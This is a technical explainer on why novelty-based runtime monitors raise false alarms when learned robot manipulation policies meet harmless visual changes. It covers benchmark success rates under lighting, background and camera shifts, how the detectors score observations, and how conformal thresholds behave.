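# False alarms from harmless visual change in learned robot manipulation policies

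## What is a false alarm when a robot sees something unfamiliar?

A robot manipulation policy is a learned model that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own position and often a written instruction into movements of an arm and gripper. Engineers usually train one by imitation. People guide the robot through a task many times, and the model learns to reproduce the movements that went with each image. Such a policy can fail with little warning, so many research groups also run a second program, called a runtime monitor, that raises an alarm when an attempt appears likely to fail. Some monitors measure how unfamiliar the camera image is, so they can also raise alarms over harmless changes, such as a different lamp or a new object at the back of the table.

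*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A robot arm ran a policy named SmolVLA, which had learned three tasks from 100 demonstrations each, including placing a bowl on a plate. The researchers then added background objects that were new to the policy, such as fruit or a pan, and recorded 152 attempts across the three tasks, of which 85 succeeded. One of the monitors they tested scores only how unfamiliar the policy's input is. On the bowl task, it flagged every failed attempt, but also about 73% of the successful ones, in which the arm placed the bowl on the plate despite the unfamiliar scene.

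### Policies, monitors and what an alarm sets off

SmolVLA is a generalist policy, so it had already been trained on many tasks and scenes before it was shown the bowl. Developers often fine-tune such a pretrained policy for a specific job. The best-known kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which joins a network trained on images and text to a part that outputs movements. Pretraining is one reason a policy may cope with a scene that its fine-tuning data never contained. It also makes the policy's limits hard to locate. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis on runtime monitoring, it is often unclear how a change in the environment relates to the range in which a policy is reliable, especially for policies that start from internet-pretrained models.

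The policy works in a loop. In the bowl experiment, SmolVLA predicted 30 future actions at a time (an action chunk), carried out 15 of them, took new images and predicted again. The monitor usually runs once per cycle. One attempt, from the start to success or failure, is a rollout. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) defines monitoring as computing a number from a window of recent observations and actions, and raising an alarm when that number passes a threshold set on successful rollouts. The number grows as the behaviour departs from normal successful execution. A novelty detector is the special case in which the number depends only on the observation, or on the policy's embedding of it (the vector of internal features the policy computes from it), and not on actions or outcomes.

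A whole rollout is commonly flagged if the score crosses the threshold even once. Rollouts in the bowl experiment and its two companion tasks lasted 160 to 500 timesteps, so a monitor that computed a score at every new chunk had ten to just over thirty chances to raise an alarm in each rollout.

What happens next depends on the system. The robot may simply stop. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, have a drone in mind that either switches to a highly conservative policy or ceases operations. Another option is to ask for help. In the system of Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EQC*, several high scores in a row suspend the policy, an expert finishes the task from that point, and the expert's recording goes into the next round of training. (In one of their experiments the expert was itself a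 robot agent, running on GPT-6 Astra.)

None of these responses is guaranteed to prevent a failure. *Body and Soul* (2026) identifies recovery after an alert as the bottleneck, and cites a study that predicted failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved success. Even a correct alarm may therefore not help, and a false alarm interrupts a task that the robot was about to finish.

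### Unfamiliar scenes and failed tasks

In machine learning, an observation is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Either kind can occur in a rollout that succeeds or one that fails, which gives four combinations.

| | The rollout succeeds | The rollout fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar observation** | Bowl placed in a scene like the demonstrations. An alarm is false. | The grip slips in a scene like the demonstrations. An alarm is correct, but novelty gives no reason for one. |
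| **Unfamiliar observation** | Bowl placed with fruit in the background. An alarm is false, and a novelty detector is likely to raise it. | The arm misses the bowl after the scene has changed. An alarm is correct. |

A false alarm is an alarm on a rollout that would succeed if the policy continued, so false alarms can occur in both cells on the left. Those in the lower left come from harmless visual change. A novelty detector that flags the fruit correctly detects that the fruit is new, and its alarm is false only as a prediction that the policy will fail.

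Failures in familiar conditions, the upper right cell, are easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues list contact slip, occlusion and compounding control error as common reasons why a policy fails in an ordinary setup, and for one of their tests they collected 25 failed rollouts of a block-stacking task using only its nominal block arrangements. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, point out that an unusual observation may be harmless and that a familiar one may come just before a failure, which are the two off-diagonal cases.

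These two cells are also hard for a monitor to tell apart. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) sorted their rollouts into the same four groups and tested whether a score ranks failures in familiar scenes above successes in unfamiliar ones. A score that perfectly measured novelty and nothing else would rank them the wrong way round. Actual novelty scores do better, partly because a rollout that starts in a familiar scene can drift into unfamiliar states as it goes wrong.

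### Two meanings of "irrelevant"

Papers on this subject often call a visual change irrelevant or benign. Sometimes they mean that the goal and the correct physical actions stay the same, and sometimes that a particular policy still performs as well as before. The term "task-irrelevant" is best kept for the first meaning, and a change that doesn't worsen a policy's results can be called harmless to that policy.

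Mahato and Ren tested a strict form of task-irrelevant change. They ran OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters, in a simulator and altered only the rendered image before it reached the policy. The positions of the objects, the physics, the instruction and the rule for success stayed the same. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced successes from 57 to 17 in 100 rollouts, so the change greatly harmed this policy even though it was task-irrelevant. Shifting the colour channels produced no failures in 100 rollouts. That result is odd and calls for some caution, because the policy failed 43 times with the image untouched.

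Farid and colleagues instead define relevance by a change's effect on the policy's performance. They assign each attempt a cost, for instance 0 if the robot lifts the object and 1 if it does not, and count a new set of environments as out-of-distribution only if the policy's expected cost there is higher than in training. If a drone's policy is insensitive to colour and lighting, changes in them should not trigger its detector. The same changes could count as out-of-distribution for another policy in the same rooms.

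The two meanings come apart to different degrees for different kinds of change:

- Lighting. A dimmer lamp moves nothing, so the correct actions stay the same. Whether the policy still performs them depends on its training.
- Background. A new tablecloth or wall is also task-irrelevant, provided that the surface has the same height and friction.
- Distractor objects. Fruit behind the plate leaves the correct path of the arm alone. Fruit on the plate does not, because the robot must now go around it or move it. The same object is task-irrelevant in one place and relevant a hand's breadth away.
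- A moved camera. The bowl and the plate stay where they were, and the gripper must travel to the same points in space. But the bowl now appears at different pixels. A policy that learned to reach for a certain spot whenever the bowl appeared in a certain part of the image will reach for the wrong spot.

Moving the camera leaves the correct actions unchanged but changes how pixels map to actions, and that mapping is what the policy has learned. Zhang and colleagues tested the VLA π0 on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark whose perturbations keep the meaning of each task. It succeeded in 94.2% of rollouts without perturbation, 79.6% under changed lighting and 15.8% under changed camera viewpoints. After they retrained it with a different objective, it succeeded in 61.7% of rollouts under changed camera viewpoints. The camera changes were the same in both tests, so the difference in success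 rate came from the policy.

Even for one policy, the same visual change can cause failure in some rollouts and not in others. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test set in which a real robot handled an unfamiliar black cup in place of the familiar green one. The robot succeeded in 30 rollouts and failed in 20, so nobody could have labeled the cup "harmless" or "harmful" beforehand.

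Some changes are relevant to the task but still harmless. The 2025 study by Römer and colleagues created unfamiliar situations by changing the sizes of blocks and the positions of targets, which alters the correct movements, and some of the policies still coped in some of those rollouts. The study's "benign OOD" category therefore includes more than visual change, and its results apply only indirectly to the example of fruit in the background.

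Whether an alarm counts as false depends on the outcome of the individual rollout. Task-irrelevance is useful for designing tests in which only the scene's appearance varies, because a researcher can check before the robot moves whether a change is relevant to the task.

### Counting false alarms

In a made-up example, a policy attempts a task 100 times in front of an unfamiliar background, and a monitor scores every attempt.

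| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rollout fails** | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| **Rollout succeeds** | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

In this field, failure is conventionally the positive class because the monitor is meant to detect it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed rollouts that the monitor flags, here 27 of 30, or 0.90. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of successful rollouts that it doesn't flag, here 42 of 70, or 0.60. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the TNR, or 0.40. The 73% in the bowl experiment is also a false-alarm rate.

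Balanced accuracy is the mean of TPR and TNR, which is 0.75 here. Researchers prefer it to plain accuracy because successes and failures are rarely equal in number. A monitor that never raises an alarm would have a plain accuracy of 0.70 on this table but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as a monitor that always raises one.

Alarm precision is the share of alarms that fall on failing rollouts: 27 of 55, or 0.49. For an operator who has to walk over to the robot each time, it may be the most telling of these numbers, and balanced accuracy hides it. Precision depends on how often the policy fails. If *p* is the share of rollouts that fail, then

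precision = TPR × *p* / (TPR × *p* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *p*)).

If the policy improves until it fails in 10 attempts out of 100, and the monitor's TPR and TNR stay the same, the monitor now flags 9 failures and 36 successes. Precision drops to 0.20, so four alarms in five are false, but balanced accuracy stays the same. If the policy never fails, every alarm is false and the TPR is undefined. This happened to Mahato and Ren, whose colour shift produced no failures.

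A monitor can seem to warn rarely or often depending on whether warnings are measured per timestep or per rollout. The same study set the threshold for its best monitor using rollouts with unaltered images. On those rollouts, warnings were active in only 2.63% of the timesteps, but there were 3.32 separate warnings per rollout. Not all of these were necessarily false, since the policy also fails on unaltered images.

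### What a halted run cannot show

Calculating any of these quantities requires knowing what outcome the policy would have reached on its own. The 2025 study by Römer and colleagues accordingly defines the monitor's job as detecting situations in which the policy would not complete the task if it ran for the remaining time. When an alarm halts the robot, that outcome can no longer be observed. If an expert then takes over and places the bowl, the success doesn't show whether the policy would have placed it.

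Researchers therefore record alarms passively, without letting the monitor affect the robot. They let the policy run to the end, log the observations and actions, label the rollout by its outcome, and work out the timestep at which each monitor would have raised an alarm. Passive recording also allows a fair comparison, because many monitors can score the same rollouts. Römer and colleagues, for example, applied five monitors to the 152 attempts with fruit and pans. Mahato and Ren likewise keep their main analysis passive and report responses to warnings separately. One such response replaces the policy's action with a dummy action while a warning is active, which changes the rollout being measured.

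Passive recording is also limited because it captures only one outcome for each alarm. Many current policies generate actions by random sampling, so the same policy in the same situation may succeed on one try and fail on the next. Suppose a rollout had a 40% chance of failing when the alarm came, but happened to succeed. The alarm is counted as false, although a cautious operator might well have wanted the warning. With enough rollouts, the rates still describe how often alarms interrupt successes, but the label on any one alarm is weak evidence of whether it was reasonable.

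The method also requires failures that do little harm, such as a dropped bowl or a toppled block. Researchers cannot simply let the policy continue when a failure would endanger people or the robot, which is one reason most of the available measurements come from simulators and tabletop tasks. If a deployed robot halts at every alarm, its operator can log the failures the monitor missed but cannot tell which alarms were false. To estimate how many are false, the operator would have to let the policy continue through some alarms, under supervision, and count how often it finishes the task.

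## Which visual changes do manipulation policies survive?

The number of possible false alarms depends on how often policies still succeed after the lighting, background or clutter changes. A success rate under changed conditions is hard to interpret without the rate under the original conditions. A robot that succeeds 65% of the time in front of a new background may have succeeded 65% or 95% of the time in front of the old one.

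### Seven kinds of change in simulation

The most systematic figures come from simulators, where researchers can change one thing and hold the rest still. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, started from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, and altered the test scenes in seven ways:

- Light conditions: the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows.
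- Background textures: new wall textures from a collection of 950, or a new surface on the table or floor.
- Camera viewpoints: the third-person camera moves up to twice as far away, shifts around the scene, or turns in place by 2° to 10°.
- Sensor noise: blur, jitter and similar distortions of the image.
- Objects layout: extra objects from a set of 416 appear in the scene, or the target object starts in a different position.
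- Robot initial states: the arm starts in a different pose.
- Language instructions: a language model rewrites the instruction.

The last two families test something other than the scene's appearance. Distractor objects belong to the layout family rather than the background family, so a layout score combines adding objects, which leaves the correct movements unchanged, with moving the target, which changes them. Fei and colleagues also scored the two changes separately. For five of their ten models, including π0, extra objects lowered success only marginally, while moving the target lowered it a great deal.

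Success rates for seven of the ten models, in percent:

| Policy | Unperturbed | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 1.1 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 | 4.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 4.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 16.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 59.7 |
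| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 15.8 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 66.4 |

Averaged over all ten models, moving the camera lowers performance by 62 points, adding sensor noise by 40, changing the lighting or the layout by 30 each, and changing the background by 23. The drops vary widely between models. Changing the lighting lowers performance by 6 to 15 points for five of the models and by 27 to 72 for the other five, so it makes little sense to call a lighting change harmless without naming the policy.

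Zhang and colleagues also compare π0 with OpenVLA, but their figures for the two policies are not strictly comparable. The π0 figures match those above from Fei and colleagues' first analysis, while the OpenVLA figures (8.1% under lighting changes, 34.8% under background changes and 0.8% under camera changes) match the finished benchmark of 10,030 tasks. On the finished benchmark, π0 scores 85.0%, 81.4% and 13.8%, so the contrast between the two policies holds with either set of π0 figures.

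Newer policies have narrowed the gap between changed and unchanged scenes. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world-action model, a policy that predicts future observations along with its actions. It succeeds in 98.2% of unperturbed LIBERO rollouts and 87.8% of rollouts across the seven families of perturbations. π0.5, the successor to π0, scores 2.1 points lower on the perturbed rollouts. Under background changes alone, the ΔWAM model reaches 94.1%, and two competitors do better. The paper reports that viewpoint shifts remain a problem. Progress is also uneven across models. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 fell from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus with the same trained weights.

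The same ordering appears outside LIBERO. *The Colosseum* (2024) had already varied layout, background, lighting and camera in another simulator. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) summarises such benchmarks as showing that generalist policies are usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting positions than to lighting and background texture. *RoboLab* (2026), a high-fidelity simulation benchmark, reports the most favourable results. Policies succeeded in 90% to 100% of rollouts under new shadows, shifted colour temperature and 500-fold changes in light intensity, so lighting can have lowered success by at most ten percentage points. Ten new backgrounds and four new table textures lowered success by less than 5%.

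*RoboLab* also found that policies tolerated a displaced external camera fairly well, but often succeeded only when the robot's wrist camera stayed close to its usual pose. LIBERO-Plus moves only the third-person camera, so OpenVLA-OFT's 59.7% shows that a policy can partly make do with an undisturbed wrist view, but not what would happen if the wrist camera were displaced.

### Tests on real robots

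Physical tests are much smaller, and their results are less consistent. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report the smallest effect in *HABIT*, a dataset of demonstrations in which a person shares the table with a two-armed robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 on these demonstrations, then enclosed the workspace with a nature-scene backdrop that hid the laboratory from every camera. Success stayed at 65% on a task where the robot collects cans while the person clears other rubbish. It fell from 70% to 65%, a difference of one trial, on a task where the robot puts a bread roll into the container the person points to.

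With 20 trials per condition, such results are compatible with a true difference of up to about 30 points in either direction. The tabletop also stayed the same, and Song and colleagues note that the test puts a bound on sensitivity to background appearance but does not demonstrate transfer to a new environment. A smaller-looking change seems to have reduced success more. When the person wore colours absent from the training data, average success over six tasks fell from 75.8% to 65.0%, or 13 fewer successes in 120 trials. That gap is at the edge of what chance could produce, but it is a reason not to judge a change by how much of the image it covers.

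*Ego Guidance* (2026) put the same base model, π0.5, through harsher changes, again after fine-tuning. The researchers dimmed the white light and switched on a coloured lamp that cycled 1.5 times a second, covered the table with a checkered cloth, or placed a similar object next to the target: a carrot beside the cucumber, more flowers beside the flower. Successes out of 10:

| Task | Unperturbed | Coloured, cycling light | Checkered tablecloth | Similar object beside target |
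|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber transfer | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Flower handover | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The effect of a background change may depend a good deal on where it is in the scene, since a tablecloth surrounds the object the robot has to find and grasp, while a backdrop is behind it. The same change can also be mild or severe for one base model depending on the task. The tablecloth led to two fewer successes on one task and seven fewer on the other.

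The term "distractor" is just as broad. LIBERO-Plus picks its extra objects at random, so they will seldom resemble the target. Placing a carrot beside a cucumber tests whether the policy can tell the two apart, and π0.5 lost more than half its successes in that test.

Other real-robot studies also find substantial losses from changes that look minor to a person. *Mask World Model* (2026) tested policies on four tasks with new tablecloths, brighter or dimmer light, and recoloured task objects, running 20 trials for each task under each change. The most robust policy retained 62% of its unperturbed success. It succeeded in 56.3% of trials under changed lighting and 42.5% with recoloured objects. In *RobustVLA* (2025), every policy, including π0, succeeded in all unperturbed trials after fine-tuning on 25 demonstrations per task, but an added neon light was among the changes that made the baseline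 policies fail.

The most severe failures occurred in single-task policies rather than generalists. In *TACTIC*, Bien, Oliveira Makowski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate policy for each of four tasks on about 100 demonstrations, using two cameras and touch sensors in the gripper. They tested the best policy for each task ten times with distractor objects on the table and ten times in a darkened room with moving disco lights. The policy for plugging in a USB-C cable completed 80% of its rollouts in the normal scene. With distractors, it inserted the plug twice but never completed the whole task. Under the disco lights, it never picked up the plug.

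The policy for tightening a nut, by contrast, completed 90% of normal rollouts and did equally well under both changes. Bien and colleagues attribute this to the policy giving less weight to the cameras and more to touch and joint positions. To test that, they ran a similarly built policy on the USB-C task under the disco lights, and it inserted the plug in 3 of 10 attempts. In normal light, the 80% policy did better than this one. The nut task itself probably also reduced the need for the image, because the nut is already in place and the robot can feel when it is tight.

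### Pretraining, data or architecture?

Large-scale pretraining, a common explanation for robustness, is evidently not enough by itself. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, a variant with a later fine-tuning recipe, start from the same pretrained model, yet one lost 72 points under lighting changes and the other lost 11. Large-scale pretraining on robot data may not be strictly necessary either, since *ΔWAM* reached the best overall score in its comparison without it, while several of its rivals used it. Other kinds of pretraining could still contribute to robustness, since world-action models generally build on pretrained video models, as Römer and colleagues describe in their 2026 study.

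There is little evidence that pretraining on robot data helps policies survive visual changes. *Ego Guidance* compares π0.5 with the study's own policy, which learned partly from first-person videos of people. On the flower task, the study's policy dropped from 8 successes to 2, 2 and 0 under the three changes. π0.5 did better, and the researchers hypothesise that it benefits from its large-scale training on two-armed robots. On the cucumber task, however, the study's policy held up better, with 9 successes before the changes and 9, 8 and 5 under them.

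*Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) comes nearer to isolating the visual part of a policy. All its policies learned only from demonstrations in the standard scene, and the researchers then added a bulb, dimmed the lights, or put a red book and a toy tower on the table. The policy with the proposed pretraining had the highest success rate under every change. This does not show that the pretraining reduced the losses, because a policy that starts ahead can lose as much as the others and still finish first. In *WLA³* (2026), the policy averaged 81.9% on a real robot under unseen object positions, lighting and backgrounds, 15.7 points above a π0.5 trained on the same task demonstrations. That lead, too, may reflect either smaller losses or a policy that was already better without the changes.

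The case for data diversity is stronger, provided the training data include the kind of change the policy later faces. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 additional successful demonstrations with altered scenes and continued training OpenVLA-OFT on them. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success under lighting and background changes was already above 90% and rose by only two or three points. The camera result suggests that much of the sensitivity to viewpoint comes from a gap in the training data rather than a fixed limit of the architecture. But the new demonstrations came from the same automated pipeline as the test scenes, so the model was trained on the same kinds of change it was tested on. The result does not show that the model would tolerate other kinds of camera change.

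More varied training data does not always make a policy more robust to visual change. One version of OpenVLA-OFT was trained on all four LIBERO task suites together, and the standard version on each suite separately. With the combined training, lighting changes lowered the success rate by 6 points instead of 11, but background changes lowered it by 14 instead of 5. Fei and colleagues also credit diverse training for the robustness of π0 and π0-fast, but their table only partly supports this. Of the ten models, π0-fast loses the least when the camera moves, 19 points, but π0 loses 78, and OpenVLA-OFT does better than both under lighting and background changes.

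*RobustVLA* reports that π0 became more robust on real robots as its fine-tuning data grew larger and more varied. Song and colleagues similarly suspect that changing the operators' clothes during data collection limited how much unseen clothing hurt performance, but they did not test this by training a policy without that variation.

The wrist camera is the clearest single architectural factor. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT lost 27 points instead of 11 under lighting changes and 79 instead of 37 under camera changes, but its loss under background changes was about the same. Fei and colleagues also replaced the third-person image with a black frame and left the wrist image intact, and three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. With both images black, success fell to nearly zero. They attribute the wrist camera's benefit to its close-up view of the gripper and the object,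 which changes little when the room does. That explanation is incomplete, because OpenVLA also uses only the third-person view but loses 72 points under lighting changes, compared with 27 for OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera.

*Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) is unusually informative about design because it compares three policies trained on the same 50 demonstrations per task. All three take 3D point clouds as input instead of ordinary images. In the standard scene, they succeeded in 70%, 48% and 40% of rollouts. In two cluttered scenes, the first succeeded in 94 of 162 rollouts (58%), while the other two succeeded in 14 and 9. The first policy lets each predicted action draw on local features of the scene, while the other two condense the scene into one summary, which clutter could plausibly distort. But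 the first policy also differs in other ways, and the researchers tested its components one at a time only in the standard scene.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining, data and architecture each affect robustness to visual change, but most of the comparisons change two or three of them at once. Separating their effects would require training one architecture on identical demonstrations, with and without pretraining, and comparing how much performance each version loses under each visual change.

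Some of this robustness may come from memorised object positions. When Fei and colleagues moved the target object, models that had performed well with extra objects often failed, and they concluded that the models had memorised where the target usually stands. A new background would not affect a policy that simply reaches for that position. The black-frame test shows that the models do need images, so memorisation can only be part of the explanation. It still matters for how well the results generalise, because Song and colleagues also returned objects to roughly their training positions before each trial. A background change that appears harmless under those conditions might do more harm in a kitchen where the objects also move.

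### Why "generalists are robust" is too broad

For a recent VLA with a wrist camera, new wall or table textures and ordinary lighting changes are usually harmless or nearly so in simulation. A new backdrop also looked harmless on a real robot, but in only 40 trials. For OpenVLA, also a generalist, even these changes usually make the task fail. Unrelated objects away from the arm's path seem to have little effect on many policies in simulation, but objects that resemble the target, patterned cloths under it and strong coloured light have all greatly reduced success on physical robots. Moving the camera harms most policies unless they were trained to handle it. The label "generalist" describes how broadly a model was trained, and it rarely predicts which of these changes the model will tolerate.

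Most of the figures also come from tests that change one thing at a time, which rarely happens in real rooms. When the sun comes out, the brightness, the shadows and the colour of the table change together. Fei and colleagues applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each combination, and found that success was consistently lower than it would be if the two effects were independent. Zhang and colleagues report results from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark whose harder setting varies clutter, lighting, background, table height and instructions at once. π0's average success rate was 18% in that setting, compared with 49% in the clean setting. Changing the table height also changes the correct movements, so not all of that loss comes from appearance.

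The usefulness of a novelty-based alarm therefore depends on both the policy and the type of visual change. If a detector flagged every rollout with a changed background in Fei and colleagues' first analysis, the share of its alarms that were false would equal the policy's success rate: 92% for OpenVLA-OFT, 79% for π0 and 25% for OpenVLA. If it instead flagged every rollout with a moved camera, only 16% of its alarms on π0 would be false. Some of the correct alarms would be coincidental, since π0 also fails in about 6% of rollouts when nothing in the scene has changed.

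## Why do novelty detectors react to changes the policy can ignore?

Imitation policies learn from successful demonstrations, so a rollout that goes wrong usually reaches situations absent from the training data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this observation with FAIL-Detect, a monitoring method that treats failed rollouts as out-of-distribution and looks for unfamiliar inputs, without needing examples of failure. But a novelty detector measures how far an observation differs from the training data in everything its input records, while the policy's action may depend on only part of that input.

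### How four detectors score an observation

Random network distillation (RND) starts with a target network that has random weights, which stay fixed. It turns any input into an arbitrary list of numbers. Engineers then train another network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers on familiar data. On unfamiliar inputs the predictor has had no practice, so its error tends to grow. With *e* as the policy's embedding of an observation, the score is the distance between the two outputs:

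score = ‖predictor(*e*) − target(*e*)‖

Römer and colleagues' 2025 study introduced RND-OE, a version of random network distillation (RND) that works on embeddings. They gave the target network four layers and the predictor six so that the predictor could copy the target closely on familiar data. They trained RND-OE on successful rollouts without using the robot's actions. FAIL-Detect includes an RND variant that also takes the planned actions as input, so it is not a pure novelty detector.

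FAIL-Detect introduces a score, logpZO, based on flow matching, which many current policies also use to generate actions. A network learns velocities that move samples of random noise until they are distributed like the training embeddings. The detector reverses this process to map a new embedding to a point *z* in the space of noise. A familiar embedding should map to a *z* that looks like ordinary noise, while an unfamiliar one tends to map to a point far from the origin. The score is the squared length ‖*z*‖². The probability density of Gaussian noise is proportional to exp(−‖*z*‖²/2), so a high score means that *z* is improbable. Xu and colleagues prefer this score to the likelihood of the embedding itself, which requires a quantity that is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

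Römer and colleagues (2026) replace the full path with one backward step, *z* = *e* − *w*(*e*), where *w*(*e*) is the network's velocity at the data end of the path. This shortcut changes what the score measures. The ideal velocity at that end is *e* minus the average noise. The average noise is zero, so an ideal network would return *e* and the score would be zero for every input. A high score must then come from the network's error on inputs unlike its training data, much as in RND.

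Both research groups also tested a clustering detector, PCA-kmeans. It uses principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which the training embeddings vary most. It then groups the training data into 64 clusters and scores a new observation by its distance to the nearest cluster centre.

An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. Once it has been trained on familiar data, its reconstruction error serves as the novelty score. Xu and colleagues mention earlier work that used this error to detect anomalies in mobile robots, but do not include the method in their comparison.

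When a novelty score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error on raw pixels, it can depend more on how much of the image changes than on how much the change matters to the task. Suppose a 96 × 96 image has brightness values from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs a dimmed scene at its old brightness. An error of 0.1 at each of the 9,216 pixels gives a total squared error of about 92. If the gripper has dropped its block and the autoencoder reconstructs the block as still in the gripper, an error of 0.5 at 100 pixels adds only 25. The autoencoder may also reconstruct the dimmed scene correctly, and then the score hardly changes.

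### An embedding with two parts

A made-up embedding of just two numbers, (*u*, *v*), shows the problem in its simplest form. Let *u* describe where the bowl is relative to the gripper, and *v* how bright the scene is. The policy's action depends only on *u*. In familiar rollouts, both numbers vary independently around zero, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The detector scores the squared distance from the centre of the familiar data:

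*s* = *u*² + *v*²

The clustering detector with a single cluster would rank observations the same way. The full version of logpZO would give exactly this score, because these embeddings already follow the noise distribution and the flow does not move them.

Now someone changes the lamp, and *v* rises by *d*. The new score is

*u*² + (*v* + *d*)² = *s* + 2*dv* + *d*²

Because *v* averages zero, the middle term does too, and the mean score rises by *d*², from 2 to 18 when *d* = 4. The value of *u* has not changed, so the policy produces the same action as before.

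Suppose instead that the lamp stays the same but the arm drifts off course, shifting *u* by 3, which is enough to miss the bowl. The mean score rises by 9, to 11. The harmless change produces the higher score, so no threshold on *s* can reliably flag the missed grasp without also flagging the new lamp.

Constant lighting in the laboratory can make the reaction stronger. If *v* had varied with a standard deviation of only 0.1 in training, the full logpZO flow would stretch that narrow range to match the spread of the noise, so a shift of 1 in *v* would add 100 to the score. Principal component analysis could instead stop the clustering detector from responding to the lamp, because it may discard a direction in which the training data hardly varied. But in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, a change of lighting is unlikely to lie entirely in the discarded directions.

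### Where real policies depart from the example

The example assumes that the policy ignores brightness completely, but real networks mix brightness and position. A policy may cope with a dimmer lamp but fail in near-darkness. Changed lighting reduced OpenVLA's success much more than OpenVLA-OFT's, which suggests that OpenVLA is far from ignoring brightness and OpenVLA-OFT is much closer.

The example also assumes that the lamp adds a constant amount to *v* and does not change *u*. On a real table, shadows move with the arm, and glare can hide the bowl's rim and so disturb the policy's estimate of where the bowl is.

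The example's detector weights both numbers equally, but a trained detector may not, and an RND score need not grow with *d*² or even grow steadily. Xu and colleagues observed that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. A detector like that might underreact to a change of scene. The example shows why false alarms arise, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each detector.

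A generalist policy and its novelty detector can also differ in training data. SmolVLA's pretraining covered many scenes, but Römer and colleagues trained the novelty detector for the bowl task only on that task's demonstrations. Fruit on a table could therefore be new to the detector even if the policy had been trained on similar scenes.

### How 20 successful rollouts set the threshold

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the alarm threshold using only successful rollouts. The engineer runs the policy in familiar conditions until it has succeeded 20 times, records the highest score in each successful rollout, and sorts these 20 scores.

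Suppose that each rollout in the two-part example yields 20 independent scores. The three largest of the 20 rollout maxima would then typically be about 9.7, 10.6 and 12.0. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, the engineer sets the threshold at the 19th smallest maximum, 10.6.

The guarantee comes from ranking a new successful rollout with the 20 calibration rollouts by their highest scores. If all 21 rollouts come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 21 places. Its highest score exceeds the 19th-lowest calibration value only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. In general, with *M* calibration rollouts and an allowed false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the calibration value at rank (*M* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Here *M* is 20 and δ is 0.1, so the rank is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19.

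The rounding matters in small samples. The plain 90% quantile of 20 values is the 18th, which would allow a false-alarm rate of 3/21, or 14%. Römer and colleagues describe their threshold as the plain 90% quantile and used only 10 calibration rollouts for each real-robot task. Taking the 9th of 10 values would allow a rate of 18%. Their thresholds may therefore allow somewhat more than 10% false alarms even in familiar scenes, depending on how the software interpolates.

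Even with the correct threshold, the 9.5% is an average over all the sets of 20 rollouts the engineer might have collected. Any one set has about a 7% chance of producing a true false-alarm rate above 20%. The calibration rollouts should also be separate from the detector's training data, because a detector tends to give low scores to data it was trained on. Römer and colleagues (2025) used the same rollouts for both purposes. They acknowledge that this breaks the strict guarantee but report that it worked well. The guarantee also covers only successful rollouts, so it doesn't establish what share of failures the monitor will flag.

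### Why the bound lapses when the lighting changes

The ranking argument requires that the new rollout could equally well take any place among the 21. A new lamp removes that condition, because every rollout under it has scores from a different distribution. In the two-part example, the effect on the threshold of 10.6 is as follows:

| Situation | Mean score | Single scores above 10.6 |
|---|---|---|
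| Familiar lighting, normal movement | 2 | 0.5% |
| New lamp (*v* shifted by 4), same movement | 18 | 81% |
| Familiar lighting, arm off course (*u* shifted by 3) | 11 | 46% |

With 20 scores per rollout, a 0.5% chance of a false alarm per score adds up to the intended false-alarm rate of about 10% per rollout. Under the new lamp, the rate is nearly 100%, although the policy succeeds as often as before. A change of scene does not always raise the false-alarm rate, since the detector's score may not depend on what changed. But conformal prediction no longer bounds the rate after such a change.

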